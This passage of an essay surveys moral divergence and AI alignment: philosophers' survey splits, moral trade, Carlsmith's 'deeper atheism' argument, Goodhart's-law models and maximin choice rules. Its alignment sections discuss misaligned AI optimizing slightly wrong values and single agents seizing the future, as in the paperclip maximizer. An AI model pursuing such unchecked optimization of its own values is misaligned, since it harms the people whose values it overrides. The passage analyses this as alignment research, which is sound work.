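Nobody can survey extrapolated people, but philosophers have at least spent more time than most on moral questions. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 48% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that eating meat is permissible in ordinary circumstances, while about 45% favored vegetarianism or veganism. The survey also asked about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they wanted but cut them off from reality. About 77% said they would not enter it, and 13% said they would.

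The philosophers agreed much more about the remote case than about the familiar one, which counts against the idea that agreement always declines as cases become stranger. But the experience machine is only a mild test of Alexander's claim, because it concerns what one person would choose for their own life rather than what to do with a universe.

Neither result shows what reflection would do. The split over meat could come from different beliefs about animal minds, which better science might correct, or from different values that no discovery would change. Philosophers also have ordinary human brains and short careers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, compares even the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. The agreement about the machine could also change with more reflection, which might show that some people refuse only because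 they are attached to the life they already have.

### Trade between moral views

If values don't converge, people could still bargain. Toby Ord discussed such bargains in *Moral Trade* (2015). For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a more promising route than widespread convergence. People with fairly conventional values might be content with a utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

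This works much less well if both groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible uses. An equal split would give each group only half of what it wanted. Similar values can even make trade harder. For example, two groups who each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Alexander's religious believer suggests another limit, because someone who finds it abominable to turn the universe into euphoric nervous tissue may object just as much if this happens only in a distant galaxy.

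Threats are a more serious danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad outcomes count as much as good ones, the future's value falls from 100% to 99% − 1% = 98% of what it could be. If they count 100 times as much, the result is

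99% − (100 × 1%) = −1%

which is worse than nothing. Even threats that nobody carries out could transfer resources to the people most willing to make them.

### Giving up on convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues propose dropping what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and want AI to help people manage it. AI systems would follow the norms of their setting, communities could customize the systems, the norms could keep changing, and authority would be spread across many centers.

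This avoids having to predict what humanity would ultimately want, and it suits AI systems that serve many communities. Its implications are less clear for a choice that affects everyone, such as whether one community may fill distant galaxies with something the others find abominable.

Yudkowsky considered a related alternative in 2004, in which the AI would extrapolate each person's wishes separately and give each person the result of their own extrapolation. He rejected it as a starting point because the programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. He argued that a collective procedure could later give power to individuals, but that this change could not be reversed. The norms Leibo and colleagues describe can change, which partly answers this objection. But different communities may still want different rules for settling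 their conflicts, and someone has to choose the initial rules.

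## How alignment writers have used the argument

Alexander's readers on LessWrong connected the essay to AI early on. In the forum's *2018 Review*, completed in early 2020, users voted on which posts from 2018 had held up best. The essay came eighth out of 75 posts, and 59 of the 430 eligible people voted. The organizers grouped it with the posts that were not about AI, but one reviewer wrote that the divergence Alexander describes "has implications on AI alignment," the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

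### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the fullest use of the essay in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (January 2024), which quotes it at length and reproduces its train map. He asks whether the usual arguments for fearing a misaligned AI also apply to other people.

He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future lacking just one part of human values could be worth almost nothing. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. An AI that lacked only a concern for contact with reality might put everyone in experience machines, and one that lacked only a concern for consciousness might build a flourishing civilization in which nobody feels anything.

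The researcher Katja Grace has objected that these are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. A face without a nose looks wrong too, she notes, but machine-learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Those systems produce typical faces, though, and Yudkowsky is worried about a system that searches for the highest-scoring option.

The argument that Carlsmith examines can be set out in four steps:

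1. Some very powerful agent will shape the future and push it as far as possible toward whatever that agent values.
2. Under such strong optimization, even slightly wrong values lead to a future worth almost nothing.
3. People's values differ at least slightly, and would still differ after reflection.
4. So, by any one person's values, almost anyone else would be as dangerous with that much power as a misaligned AI.

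The standard example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary system that turns all available matter into paperclips. The argument's conclusion is that most people are "paperclippers" relative to each other.

Carlsmith uses Alexander's essay to support the third step, since moral systems that agree on familiar cases may recommend different things to someone with unlimited power. His example compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians' is empty.

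In this example, the danger is mostly to the classical utilitarian. A classical utilitarian scores a universe by its happiness minus its suffering, while a strict negative utilitarian only subtracts the suffering. A universe with 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering scores 1,000 for the first and 0 for the second. An empty universe scores 0 for both. The classical utilitarian would lose everything if the negative utilitarian took control, but the negative utilitarian would object to the blissful universe only if it contained some suffering. So when two people want different extremes, one person's extreme may be a disaster for the other without the reverse being true.

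Carlsmith also has friends who would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be worth almost nothing.

The argument would fail if people's values converged on reflection, but he calls this convergence a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis." Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to doubt that reflection will repair an AI's values. An AI with a false belief can correct itself when its predictions fail, but nothing similar happens when it has a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. If there are no independent moral facts, people's values get no such correction either. People also want many things for themselves and their families, so Bob's ideal future may differ from Sally's simply because it is good for Bob.

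Taken to its limit, the argument would make people distrust even their future selves, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values. The "deeper atheism" of the title is this refusal to trust anyone but one's present self with great power.

Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't hold it either. He believes many people would create something far better than paperclips, and he would give up a lot to get a universe of experience machines instead. He thinks all the premises are open to question. Anyone who grants them must either accept the conclusion or add something that softens it, such as evidence that human values converge. If small differences between people's values are harmless even under strong optimization, small errors in an AI's values might also be less dangerous than Yudkowsky fears.

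He then suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent in control of everything. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and limited resources keep anyone from remaking the world alone. But a balance of power isn't enough to protect people if all the powerful agents are indifferent to them. Humans may not survive in a world divided between AIs that maximize staples and AIs that maximize thumbtacks, even though no single agent controls it.

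### Is population growth a counterexample?

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that, by this reasoning, ordinary population growth should be bad for everyone already alive, because it adds more people who don't share their values. The commenter doubted that a person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even with a larger share of the power.

Another commenter replied that ordinary life takes place in Mediocristan, where people share many concerns (almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere) and usually care about each other to some extent. Carlsmith asks what happens if Alice becomes dictator of the universe and fills the galaxies with whatever she likes best. Bob might consider that as bad as filling them with paperclips, even if he had always benefited from having Alice as a neighbor.

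The first commenter answered that values also conflict in ordinary life, as politics shows, and that people act mostly from self-interest. A selfish baker still sells bread, and a larger population brings more trade and invention. This explains why people with different values can benefit from each other, but it assumes that the baker needs customers, and an agent powerful enough to take whatever it wanted would not need any.

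A third commenter imagined a world where people want tasty food for themselves and don't care whether anyone else starves. These people would all be paperclippers relative to each other, yet they could agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. Agreement is easy because each person can eat only so much, and it would be much harder if each of them wanted every galaxy.

### When does optimizing a proxy stop helping?

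Carlsmith notes that the fragility argument needs a better account of when slightly wrong values stop tracking the right ones. Research on Goodhart's law supplies part of that account. The law holds that when people optimize a measure that stands in for a goal, the measure becomes a worse guide to the goal. For example, if a government judges schools by test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test at the expense of their education.

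Alexander's ellipse corresponds to what alignment writers call regressional Goodhart. A very high score on a proxy is usually partly due to error, so the result serves the goal less well than the score suggests. His train map is closer to extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracks the goal in familiar cases stops tracking it in the extreme cases that strong optimization reaches. In Carlsmith's informal version, the option with the highest proxy score is then no better, on average, than a random one, and Yudkowsky considers a random arrangement of the universe's matter worthless.

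Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa showed in *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (2023) that even the regressional kind can have this result. In their model, the proxy U is the sum of the true value V and an independent error X:

U = V + X

If V and X are normal with mean zero, the expected value at a proxy score of t is

E[V | U = t] = t · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

This is regression to the mean, using the r·x formula in different units. If real value and error have equal variances, half of any proxy score is real value on average. Stronger optimization for the proxy always increases expected real value, but by less than it increases the score.

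If X has a sufficiently heavy tail and V a lighter one, expected V instead falls back to its overall average as t rises. When both are normal, a very high total most likely comes from both being fairly high. When X is heavy-tailed, the total is much more likely to come from a single enormous error, which is no sign of high value.

Suppose V is normal and V and X both have variance 1. The table compares a normal error with a heavy-tailed one, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance.

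| Proxy score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The correlation between proxy and value is 0.71 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. With the heavy-tailed error, someone who stopped at a score of 4 would expect over six times as much value as someone who continued to 20. Even at 20, however, the expected value is slightly above the average of zero, so optimization in this model at worst wastes effort.

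The result also requires the error to be independent of the value. If V is normally distributed and X = V³, the error is heavy-tailed but depends on V. The proxy score, V + V³, always rises with V, so the option with the highest score is also the most valuable. For example, the score is 10 when V is 2 and 1,010 when V is 10.

Dependence can also make optimization harmful. Of the two invented scoring rules in the discussion of the train map, f is an almost perfect proxy for g in familiar cases, but pushing f high enough makes g sharply negative.

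Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law* (May 2025). They found that if the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. They also give an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, in which too much optimization backfires at a rate that depends on how heavy the error's tail is.

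Rival moral systems may not fit a model of value plus error. Someone who calls utilitarianism a flawed proxy has to say what it is a proxy for. A religious believer could treat it as a distorted version of God's will, and a utilitarian could say the reverse. The difference between the two systems is also not random noise. The utilitarian objects to a universe devoted to worship because its resources went into worship instead of pleasure, and the believer likes it for the same reason.

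The model also treats the available options as draws from a known distribution. Guzey's objection to Alexander's diagram applies here, because nobody has a representative sample of possible acts, let alone of possible universes. Thomas and Kwa's theorem shows that a good correlation in ordinary cases is compatible with very different results at the extremes, but it can't show which result to expect when people extend their moral systems to new cases.

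### Staying within familiar cases

If nobody knows how moral systems will behave at the extremes, one response is to avoid the extremes. The commenter on Alexander's essay who refused to choose between repugnant extremes wanted to "get out of Extremistan." On this view, people built morality slowly, by extending old rules to new cases, and it works because ordinary life usually offers an acceptable choice. Anyone who proposes a moral system should therefore say in which worlds it works and how to stay in them. Technology can sometimes help. Someone replied that correcting genetic defects, for example, might lead fewer people to want abortions, which are morally controversial.

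But technology has mostly pushed the other way since 1800, and staying put might require stopping everyone who wants to go further. Another commenter suggested that an AI could protect a world from outside interference without trying to improve it. Such an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of morality, but its designers would still have to decide what counts as interference. The commenter admitted that it wouldn't solve any problems inside that world and that nobody knows how to build one.

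### Choosing by the worst score

An AI could instead consider extreme options and apply the LessWrong rule, which is to scale the moral systems so that they agree on ordinary cases, then choose the option whose lowest expected score is highest. Suppose there are two systems, A and B, and three options. The last row of the table adds a coin toss between the two ideals.

| Option | Score on A | Score on B | Lowest score | Total |
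|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ideal universe | 100 | −10 | −10 | 90 |
| B's ideal universe | −10 | 100 | −10 | 90 |
| An improved version of the present | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the two ideals | 45 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

Among the first three options, the rule favors the improved present, while an AI that maximized the total would pick one of the two ideals. This is a problem for a commenter on Carlsmith's essay who hoped that adding up everyone's preferences would produce a sensible middle. The commenter pointed out that the average position of four of the rail system's endpoints is near Mount Diablo, roughly where the shared track seems to be heading. But adding up scores differs from averaging destinations, and it can easily favor a single endpoint.

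The coin toss exposes a weakness in the rule. Because the rule uses expected scores, the toss beats the improved present by 45 to 2, even though the toss is certain to produce a universe that one of the systems rates at −10. The designers could prevent this by applying the rule to final outcomes instead, but they would then give up 98 of the 100 points that either system could have had. If the two sides could divide the universe, with each half worth half as much, moral trade would get both sides 45 points without the gamble.

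The rule also gives great weight to whichever system scores an option lowest. An option that scored 1,000 on A and 1.9 on B would lose to the improved present. Adding a third system that gave advanced technology very low scores could rule out nearly everything else. The designers would have to decide which systems to include, and they could scale them only where the systems agree about ordinary cases.

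*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, a forum post, argues that how much you lose by compromising between two qualities depends on how those qualities are distributed. Its example is projects that vary in popularity and effectiveness. If both are lognormal, so that a few projects score far higher than the rest, it is better to look for a project that is exceptional on one quality than for one that is fairly good on both.

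The same reasoning applies to two moral systems. If their scores are independent and normally distributed, equally rare options lie on a circle. On a circle of radius 4, the best option for one system scores (4, 0) and an even compromise scores about (2.8, 2.8), so each system gets 71% of its best score. If the scores are instead lognormal, with each number s replaced by eˢ, the first option scores about (55, 1) and the compromise about (17, 17), so each system gets only 31% of its best score. If the best possible futures are enormously better than merely good ones, this kind of caution therefore loses a lot of value.

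### Is there a true value to miss?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay rejected the idea that people have a single set of true values, V, that a proxy could fail to match. The commenter argued that people are collections of atoms, and that anyone who wants to derive values from them has to make choices, such as which atoms belong to the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times, and that different choices produce different values. This is close to Alexander's position, and it means that an AI can't be safe simply by getting V exactly right.

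The commenter didn't conclude that anything goes, and a reply in the same thread recommended studying human values as scientists study other things and not trusting any model of them beyond the range the evidence supports. An AI could follow that advice without knowing any true V. If several reasonable models of what people want agree about curing a disease but disagree about what to do with a galaxy, the AI can cure the disease and leave the galaxy alone. People could extend the range by trying new ways of living on a small scale, but they couldn't test an irreversible decision about the whole universe in advance.
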